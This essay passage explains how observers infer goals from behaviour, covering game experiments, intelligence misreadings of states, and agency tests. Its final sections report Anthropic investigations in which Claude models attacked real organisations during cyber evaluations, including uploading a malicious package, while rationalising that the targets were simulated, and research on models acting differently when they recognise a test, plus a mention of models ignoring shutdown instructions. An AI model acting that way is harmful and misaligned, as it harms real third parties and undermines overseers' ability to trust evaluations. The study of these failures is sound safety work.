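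An observer who applied Aumann's assumptions to Nina's choice of 2 would have to conclude that she doesn't want the 3 points. On Stalnaker's approach, she may want them very much but think Omar would misunderstand her if she tried to get them.

### Do chess players stop immediately?

Most people in centipede experiments don't stop at the first move. They may be unable to follow the argument, or they may care about the other player. In 1992, the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey suggested another possibility: players think their opponent's payoffs may differ from the ones the experimenter intended. A selfish player might then continue because the other player could be generous. In Nina's first game, a 30% chance that Omar will continue is enough to make continuing worthwhile for her.

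Chess players are a natural group to test because they practise predicting an opponent's replies. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that 69% of the highly ranked chess players in their experiment stopped at the first move, and that all the grandmasters did. In a second experiment, the researchers paired students and chess players in different combinations. Students' games came closer to the backward induction result against chess players, and chess players stopped immediately more often against one another than against students. These differences suggest that people's choices depended on how rational they thought their opponent was, as well as on their own ability to reason.

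Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff got a very different result in *Checkmate* (2011), where world-class chess players almost never stopped at the first move. The chess players also played Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. If the players can add any number from 1 to 9, a player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because she can reach 100 whatever her opponent adds. The same reasoning applies to 80, 70 and so on down to 10.

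Many of the chess players used this method correctly, but how well they did at Race to 100 had no systematic relationship to what they chose in the centipede game. They could evidently reason backwards, so a failure to do so can't be the main reason they continued in the centipede game. Both players can gain from trusting each other in that game, whereas trust and generosity don't help anyone who wants to win Race to 100, where one player wins and the other loses.

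One study found that grandmasters always stopped and the other that elite players hardly ever did, so even the behaviour of the best chess players is uncertain. An observer who relied on the first study would see a grandmaster's decision to continue as strong evidence of an unusual goal or a slip, while one who relied on the second would expect almost any grandmaster to continue.

Asking players what they expect is one way to separate their beliefs from their goals. In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Wang (2015) asked people how they thought their opponents would play, and compared an ordinary centipede game with one in which the players' combined payoff stayed constant. In the ordinary game, players less often made the choice that would earn them the most money given their stated beliefs than they did in the constant-payoff game. Mistaken beliefs can't explain the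 other choices, because Wang judged each choice by the player's own beliefs. If the players reported their beliefs honestly, some either made mistakes or wanted something besides money for themselves. The difference between the two games points towards the second explanation, because continuing benefits the pair only when their combined payoff can grow.

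## How have intelligence analysts misread the goals of states?

Intelligence analysts infer a state's goals from scattered evidence, such as shipping, troop movements and half-built launch sites. They usually can't ask a foreign government what it wants, and its officials may be trying to mislead them. They also tend to treat the government as a single decision-maker, although hundreds of people may have contributed to what it did.

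### If a government did it, it must have had a reason

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that most foreign policy experts, often without realising it, infer a nation's goals by assuming that its action was the best way to achieve them.

One of his examples is an explanation of why the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. Two American specialists, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, tested possible Soviet aims against the details of the deployment. They rejected the idea that the Soviet leaders were only probing American intentions, because the Soviets were installing intermediate-range missiles as well as medium-range ones, and the intermediate-range missiles cost more and were easier to see. They concluded that the Soviet leaders wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons.

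Allison later added, half-jokingly, a "Rationality Theorem", which says that whatever a government does, an imaginative analyst can think of many goals its actions would serve perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point formally with their degenerate explanations. Allison therefore thought analysts needed strict rules about what counts as evidence of a government's aims, its options and the consequences it expected.

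### Routines and bargains

Allison proposed two other ways to explain what governments do, and used chess to illustrate them. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one person is choosing them to win. After several games, the viewer might instead suspect that separate organisations move different pieces by fixed routines, or that several players with different aims bargain over each move. Moving a black rook, for example, might lose Black a knight and gain the team nothing, but make the rook chief guardian of the "palace" at its end of the board.

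On the first alternative, an analyst explains an action by finding the organisations involved and their routines. The best guide to what an organisation will do is what it has done recently. For example, American analysts in the 1950s wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would quickly build a large force of intercontinental missiles. The Soviet army controlled the missiles until 1960, and it was mainly interested in fighting in Europe. This helps to explain why the Soviets built many shorter-range missiles but few that could reach the United States.

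Under the second alternative, the action results from bargaining among officials who want different things. It may be something that none of them intended, in which case there is no goal behind it for an analyst to find.

Routines also affect which options leaders think they have. When President Kennedy's advisers discussed the missiles in Cuba, most of them initially wanted an air strike on the missile sites alone. But American manuals classified the missiles as mobile, so the Air Force planned a much larger attack, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. A closer look later showed that moving the missiles would take six days. An observer who assumed that Kennedy could have ordered a small strike would have inferred too much from his decision not to.

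### A fairer test of the single player

Bendor and Hammond (1992) objected in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that Allison had compared his alternatives with an unnecessarily weak version of the rational government. Allison's rational government usually pursues one goal, faces no uncertainty and doesn't consider how its opponents will respond.

The first of these simplifications matters most for inferring goals. Allison argued that defending Cuba wasn't the Soviets' main aim, because they could have done it without nuclear missiles. Bendor and Hammond reply that a goal can influence a decision even if the chosen action isn't the best way to achieve that goal. The Soviet leaders could have wanted both to improve the nuclear balance and to protect Cuba, and the missiles may have been the best way to do both.

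They also describe a simple game in which the Soviets decide whether to install missiles and the Americans decide how closely to inspect Cuba. The Soviets want to install missiles only if the inspection is casual. The numbers are the American payoffs:

| | Soviets install missiles | Soviets don't |
|---|---|---|
| Americans inspect closely | 1 | −1 |
| Americans inspect casually | −1 | 2 |

Neither side can settle on one choice, because the other would take advantage of it. In equilibrium both choose at random, and the Soviets install missiles with probability 3/5. At that rate, close and casual inspection both give the Americans an average of 0.2, so they have no reason to prefer either.

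The 3/5 figure depends only on the American payoffs. If the Soviets came to value missiles in Cuba twice as much, they would still install them three times in five, but the Americans would inspect more often. An analyst who tried to infer how much the Soviets wanted missiles from how often they installed them would therefore be measuring the American payoffs.

Bendor and Hammond also criticise Allison's account of routines, because simple rules can produce complicated behaviour. A player who follows the rule "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move" will look friendly with a cooperative partner and hostile with an aggressive one. An analyst who saw both pairings might think the player's goal had changed, even though the player followed the same rule in both.

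### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962, American analysts saw the Soviet Union sending anti-aircraft missiles and other weapons to Cuba. They inferred that the main aim was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They set out this view in *SNIE 85 3 62 on Soviet Buildup* (1962), a joint estimate that the heads of the intelligence agencies approved on 19 September.

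The analysts considered nuclear missiles and recognised that these would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage. They thought a submarine base was more likely, though *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19* (1962) calls either one "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* (1962) gives the risk of American intervention as the main reason against missiles.

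An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. A month later, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962) concluded that the Soviets must have decided by the spring to turn Cuba into a military base. Soviet records and memoirs have since shown that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed the missiles in May. He wanted to protect Cuba and improve the nuclear balance, and he expected to install the missiles in secret and announce them in November.

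The analysts were therefore partly right about Khrushchev's goals, and had considered the advantage he hoped to gain, but they were wrong about his beliefs. They thought deploying missiles would be too dangerous and assumed he thought so too, but he expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place. The analysts had recognized that such beliefs mattered. Their estimate says that Soviet decisions about less powerful offensive weapons, such as light bombers, would depend on whether the Soviets thought they could introduce them without provoking an American military response.

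The analysts were also wrong about Soviet practice. The Soviets had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959, a deployment that historians documented from Russian archives decades later. Knowing about this one case wouldn't have made missiles in Cuba seem likely, but it would have weakened the argument that the Soviets never stationed such missiles abroad.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected instead that the anti-aircraft missiles were there to protect something more valuable, such as nuclear missiles. He was right, but the shipments alone were weak evidence, because the Soviets had supplied the same weapons to other countries without sending nuclear missiles afterwards. If the probability of sending them to Cuba was 0.9 when the Soviets planned to install nuclear missiles and 0.6 when they only wanted to protect Castro, the shipments favoured McCone's explanation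 by a factor of only 1.5.

Assuming a single decision-maker could also have misled analysts once the photographs arrived. Soviet troops had built the sites in their usual pattern and hadn't camouflaged them well, which made them easier to recognise. An analyst who attributed every detail to Khrushchev might have concluded that he wanted the Americans to find the missiles. Allison suggested that the builders were just following their routine. Bendor and Hammond find this plausible, but think there may have been good engineering reasons for the pattern.

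### Egypt's limited war, 1973

In early October 1973, Israeli military intelligence saw Egyptian troops and bridging equipment massing along the Suez Canal. Its analysts concluded that Egypt was holding an exercise and that war was unlikely, but Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, blamed a set of assumptions that became known as "the Concept". According to the Concept, Egypt wouldn't go to war until it could strike Israel's air bases, and Syria wouldn't go to war without Egypt. Egypt didn't yet have the aircraft it needed, so the analysts looked for peaceful explanations of what they saw.

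The analysts were right that Egypt couldn't defeat Israel, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, agreed. But his goal didn't require winning the war. In October 1972 he had told his generals to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had. They would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land within range of Egypt's own anti-aircraft missiles, and break the diplomatic deadlock by showing Israel that it would suffer heavy losses if it kept occupying Egyptian territory.

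The main error was therefore about the goal, as when an observer of Connect Four assumes the wrong winning condition. The analysts had correctly worked out that Egypt would lose an all-out war, but Sadat wasn't trying to win one. They had also overlooked the option of a short advance under the cover of missiles, which didn't require control of the air.

Once they had made this mistake, further evidence had less effect than it should have. In the last two days before the attack, the Soviet Union hurriedly evacuated the families of its advisers from Egypt and Syria. Suppose such an evacuation was 20 times as likely if war was coming as if it wasn't. An analyst who had put the chance of war at 2% should have raised it to 29%, which still makes peace more likely. An analyst who knew that Sadat might want a limited war and had started at 20% would have reached 83%.

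Analysts couldn't have inferred Sadat's aim from the result of the war either. Israeli forces recovered, crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army, but Egypt later got the Sinai peninsula back through negotiation. Historians know his aim from his orders and from participants' accounts, which is another counterexample to Collingwood's claim that nobody can recover a defeated commander's plan.

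### Iraq's missing weapons, 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraqi officials delayed inspectors, hid documents and denied until 1995 that Iraq had ever had a programme to make biological weapons. Sanctions cost the country a lot of money, and its leader, Saddam Hussein, seemed unlikely to put up with them if he had nothing to hide. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the United States and its allies invaded the following March.

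In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, led by the former weapons inspector Charles Duelfer, reported that it had found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991, and it saw no credible signs that Iraq had started making them again. Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted, which meant convincing the inspectors that he had disarmed, and he hoped to restart some of his programmes afterwards. But he also feared Iran, and to deter it he had to leave some doubt about his weapons so that it wouldn't know how weak Iraq was. He also worried that information about his palaces would help the Americans to kill him.

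Analysts had assumed that only a government with hidden weapons would obstruct inspectors. The next table shows how much this assumption matters if the analyst initially thinks there is an even chance that Iraq has weapons, and if an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors with probability 0.9.

| What the analyst assumes about an Iraq without weapons | P(obstruction, if Iraq has no weapons) | Probability of weapons after seeing obstruction |
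|---|---|---|
| It would nearly always cooperate | 0.1 | 90% |
| It might well have other reasons to obstruct | 0.5 | 64% |

The analysts also misjudged Saddam's beliefs. They could see that he was risking an invasion, and found it hard to imagine that he would do so over weapons he didn't have. According to Duelfer's report, he didn't expect the United States to invade and occupy Iraq.

Treating Iraq as a single agent also caused mistakes. In December 2002, Saddam surprised some of his own generals by telling them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, so an officer who sounded as if he was protecting a secret arsenal may have believed it existed. That year, American intelligence intercepted a conversation in which two officers discussed removing the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. This sounded like concealment, but American military researchers who later studied captured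 Iraqi records and interviewed former officials thought it was part of an attempt to comply with the United Nations.

### Were the estimates reasonable at the time?

Mistakes are easy to find once we know the outcome. All three cases are famous because the analysts were wrong, and the many times they correctly predicted that a government wouldn't attack get less attention. The cases show how goal inference can fail, but not how often it does. One surprise doesn't prove that an estimate was bad either, since events that analysts correctly give a 10% chance should still happen about one time in ten.

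Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the 1962 estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. He argued that the analysts had understood the situation better than Khrushchev, and that no method could be expected to predict exactly when an opponent would make a serious mistake. Their evidence was also thin. A CIA agent saw what looked like the rear of a large missile on 12 September, but such reports usually took 9 to 12 days to reach Washington. Refugees had also reported missiles, among a great many false reports.

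The Israeli analysts are harder to defend. Their information about Egypt's intentions had been good but was out of date, and they had reports that Sadat's plans had changed. Egypt would mass troops at the canal for either an exercise or an attack, so the fact that an exercise explained the troops was no evidence against an attack.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that it was reasonable for analysts to think Iraq probably had weapons of mass destruction, and that the true explanation would have seemed far-fetched to almost anyone in 2002. But in his view they were much too sure, and hadn't noticed how much their conclusion depended on what seemed plausible for Saddam to do and how little on direct evidence of weapons. He thought better analysis would have made them less certain without changing their minds.

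This also weakens Kent's defence. Analysts who can't predict a particular mistake can still allow for the chance of one, as an observer does by assuming noisy rationality. Even a 10% chance of nuclear missiles so close to Florida would have been a good reason to keep photographing western Cuba, but no American spy plane flew over that area between 5 September and 14 October.

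## Can changing the situation reveal what watching cannot?

An agent with a goal should change its strategy if its circumstances change and the old strategy no longer serves that goal, while an agent that only follows a routine will carry on as before. Someone studying a mouse or a computer program can often change its circumstances to see how it responds, but intelligence analysts can rarely do this with a foreign government.

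### The blue-minimising robot

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the writer Scott Alexander imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans its surroundings and fires at anything that looks blue enough. Someone watching it would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue objects.

Alexander then changes the robot's situation. A grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object into a room. A robot that wanted less blue would destroy the projector, but this one fires at the hologram every time it enters the room, without effect. Next, someone fits a lens over the robot's camera that makes yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist, and it starts shooting yellow things. Its whole program is to find whatever looks blue and fire at it, so Alexander calls it a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

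An observer could keep the original conclusion by attributing a more complicated goal to the robot, such as minimising whatever looks blue through its current lens, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. The goal fits everything the robot has done only because the observer adds an exception after each failure.

In the comments, Wei Dai described a robot that behaves in exactly the same way but does have a goal. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, wants fewer of them to be blue, and always expects a shot to change a blue cell's colour. It fires at the hologram too because it is wrong about what firing will achieve.

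The hologram test works only if the agent understands what has changed. Suppose a robot that wanted less blue and understood holograms would fire at one 5% of the time, while a robot following a routine would always fire. A single shot is then 20 times as likely to come from the robot following a routine. But if there is an even chance that the robot with the goal doesn't understand holograms, and so always fires at them, the ratio falls to 1.9. If that robot never learns, more shots cannot raise the ratio above 2.

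### Agents as systems that adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose using this test to define agents as systems that would change their strategy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe will block the water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues' example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the left or the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse may head for one side and slip to the other. An experimenter can change how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is likely to be, and let the mouse learn about each change through repeated trials. The first row of this table uses their numbers, and the other rows reverse one or both of them.

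| Chance of ending up on the side it heads for | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads left | Chance of cheese if it heads right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 70% |

If a mouse wants cheese and knows the odds, it heads right in the first and last rows and left in the middle two. A mouse that always heads for where the cheese probably is does equally well in the first two rows but goes wrong in the last two, where the best way to reach the cheese is to head away from it and slip.

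The same kind of experiment can separate what an agent wants from the means it uses. A mouse that wants only cheese adjusts to how slippery the ice is only because where the mouse ends up decides whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, that mouse will stop adjusting. A mouse that keeps adjusting must care about its position for some other reason.

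Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would go on using the heater as before even if someone changed the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it are an agent together. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because training in a different environment would have produced a different strategy, but the finished program no longer adapts. Alexander similarly thought that any goal of destroying blue things belonged to the people who built the robot.

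Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to software that recommends content. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier suggested with several colleagues that such a program be rewarded for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But designers usually build these models from past users' clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the program's strategy. By this test, the program would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

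### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a score. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal with noisy rationality than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice:

score = average log P(choice | goal, best β) − log(1 ÷ number of options)

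The observer uses the β that best predicts the agent's choices, so an imperfect agent can score above zero, and doubling all the payoffs doesn't change the score.

In their example, a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Noisy rationality predicts a rate of 80% when β is 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random choice it is ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

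| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

The score also measures how strongly each trip suggests that the mouse is goal-directed and not random. At a score of 0.19, each trip multiplies the odds that it is goal-directed by about 1.2 on average, so an observer who starts at even odds needs about 24 trips to reach 100 to 1. If the mouse never misses, each trip doubles the odds and the observer needs only seven.

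An agent gets a low score for a goal that is easy to achieve. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid from one square to four, even a perfect agent's score fell, because more strategies do well when the target is large. The Nim observer faced an extreme case when every legal move won.

The score depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the observer has to leave the agent's own actions out of the candidate goals. The score also covers only the situations in which someone has watched the agent. The blue-minimising robot would score highly until somebody brought in the projector. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may be the ones that still predict behaviour after the situation changes.

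### Choosing situations that tell goals apart

Once an observer is confident that an agent has a goal, new situations can help identify it. Rerouting the paths in the park, for example, would show whether a walker cared about the lake, like Ann, or about turning left, like Ben.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an observer who can watch a perfect agent in many environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square called x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about a square it passes on the way, y. Rearranging the walls shows that y is worth something to the agent. A further rearrangement shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away, which helps the observer compare how much the agent values each square.

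If the observer can redesign the environment completely, Amin and Singh's method finds the value of every square. The observer pairs up the squares and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. The preferred squares go through to the next round until only the best is left, and a similar contest finds the worst. For each remaining square, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst squares, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best square, the square being tested is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

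This takes few environments, because the observer sees what the agent would do in every square and can test all the squares at once. With 100 squares, seven environments are enough to find the best square and seven more to find the worst. Another seven determine the remaining values to within 0.01.

The scale itself remains arbitrary, and the observer still can't rule out that the agent wants nothing, however many environments it has seen.

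Few observers have so much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only move the walls in a 100-square maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and method they tried misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5 on average.

Watching an expert can also be expensive. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer with a fixed list of environments, such as different road conditions in a driving simulator. The observer first watches the expert in each environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the goal. It then picks the environment where the expert's choices depend most on the parts of the goal that are still uncertain.

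The performance gap between the expert and an agent trained on the inferred goal provably shrinks roughly in proportion to one divided by the number of rounds, however many environments are on the list. In experiments, the method learned an equally useful goal from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

### What an unknown planner still hides

All these methods depend on assumptions about the planner. Amin and Singh assume that the agent plans perfectly. Villin and colleagues assume that it is noisily rational with a known temperature, although they show that their guarantee still holds, with some extra error, if the temperature is wrong. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents and their goals, but the proof assumes that every agent maximises expected value in every situation the experimenter creates.

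Without such an assumption, changing the situation can't expose a perfect blunderer. In every row of the ice table, a blundering mouse that wants cheese would head the same way as one that wants to avoid cheese. The observer can tell that cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants it or wants to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues' score has the same limitation, since a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it.

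An agent that doesn't adapt is also hard to interpret. It may have no goal, or it may have failed to notice the change or work out how to respond. Explaining the change to the agent first, as in Føllesdal's test, can remove some of this doubt.

### AI models that broke into real systems

Programs are easier to test this way than people because researchers can change one piece of evidence and rerun the program from the same point. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic did this to find out why several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers.

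The models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a fictional company's systems. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in what the models were trying to do). The main reason was that the models had apparently believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

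In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reached a harsher verdict. It added a fourth incident and acknowledged that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. By then, researchers had rerun three of the models from various points in the original records, sometimes after changing the evidence.

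| Model | What it said during the incident | What it did in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Kept attacking despite clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company but part of the exercise | Attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it |
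| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, and later that the target was real, at which point it stopped | Usually kept attacking |

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

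As it became harder to believe that nothing was real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but attacked anyway. If that belief had been its only reason for attacking, it should have attacked less often. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were also much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. The model may still have sincerely believed its bad reasoning. It stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests that real harm made some difference to it.

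The reruns suggest that Opus 4.7 was careless about checking whether it had permission, but responsive to signs that it didn't. They also weaken a hopeful conclusion from July, when Anthropic pointed out that its most recent model stopped once it realised its target was real. That model usually carried on in the reruns, so the original run was poor evidence of what it would normally do.

As with Alice's poker hand, the same action suggests different goals depending on what the agent believed. A model that is sure nothing is real can attack without being willing to hurt anyone, but one that attacks despite suspecting the target is real is putting its task ahead of avoiding harm. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. It was judging its own products, but it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. A similar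 dispute arose in 2025 over whether models that ignored a shutdown instruction were protecting themselves or resolving unclear instructions.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about predicting how they would behave on a real network.

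The UK AI Security Institute ran separate tests in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test.

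A model that recognises a test may behave worse than it would on a real network because it thinks nothing is real, or better because it thinks someone is assessing it.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that no finite test can distinguish certain goals, under three assumptions:

- The observer sees the system's behaviour in only a limited set of situations.
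- The system's behaviour can depend on clues about whether a test is under way.
- At least two of the possible explanations predict the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere.

If two explanations give every action the same probability at each step of a test, they also give every possible record of the test the same probability. The evidence ratio between them is therefore always 1.

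This result follows almost immediately from the third assumption. The second assumption helps explain why the third might be true, since a system that can recognise tests could behave well only during them. It also explains why more tests of the same recognisable kind may not help. The theorem doesn't imply that the two explanations are equally likely, because an observer may have good reasons to favour one beforehand. Santos-Grueiro also doesn't claim that tests are useless or that good behaviour implies deception.

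In a simulated example, agents cross a grid containing lava. Every test layout has blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half the layouts outside the test do. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other wants to save steps and takes a risky short cut when it sees few guardrails. Each agent made 100,000 attempts in each setting:

| Agent | Failures during the test | Failures outside the test |
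|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes short cuts when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.4% |

An agent that needed the guardrails to find its way would also fail without them, even if it had no interest in shortcuts. Failures outside the test therefore don't show whether an agent has a different goal or is just less capable than it seemed.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced normal use. With the wording used in training, it gave the intended answer to every new request. With other wordings, it did so in 16% of 2,880 cases, and about two-thirds of its answers weren't in a valid form. The experiment shows that a system can learn to behave differently during tests, but not that ordinary training would teach it to. The model had learned to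 respond to particular phrases, so the experiment also shows how changing the test can expose such a system.

Making tests harder to recognise limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and normal use:

difference in the probability of any action ≤ √(2 × I)

Here, I is the amount of information the system has about whether it is being tested, calculated with natural logarithms and assuming that testing and normal use are equally likely. If the system's only clue is right 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and the difference is at most about 20 percentage points. If the clue is always right, the formula sets no useful limit. The formula also covers only average behaviour, so a system could still do something disastrous in a rare situation that no test included.

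Santos-Grueiro recommends examining a system's internal workings as well. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 and found weak signs that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state indicated.
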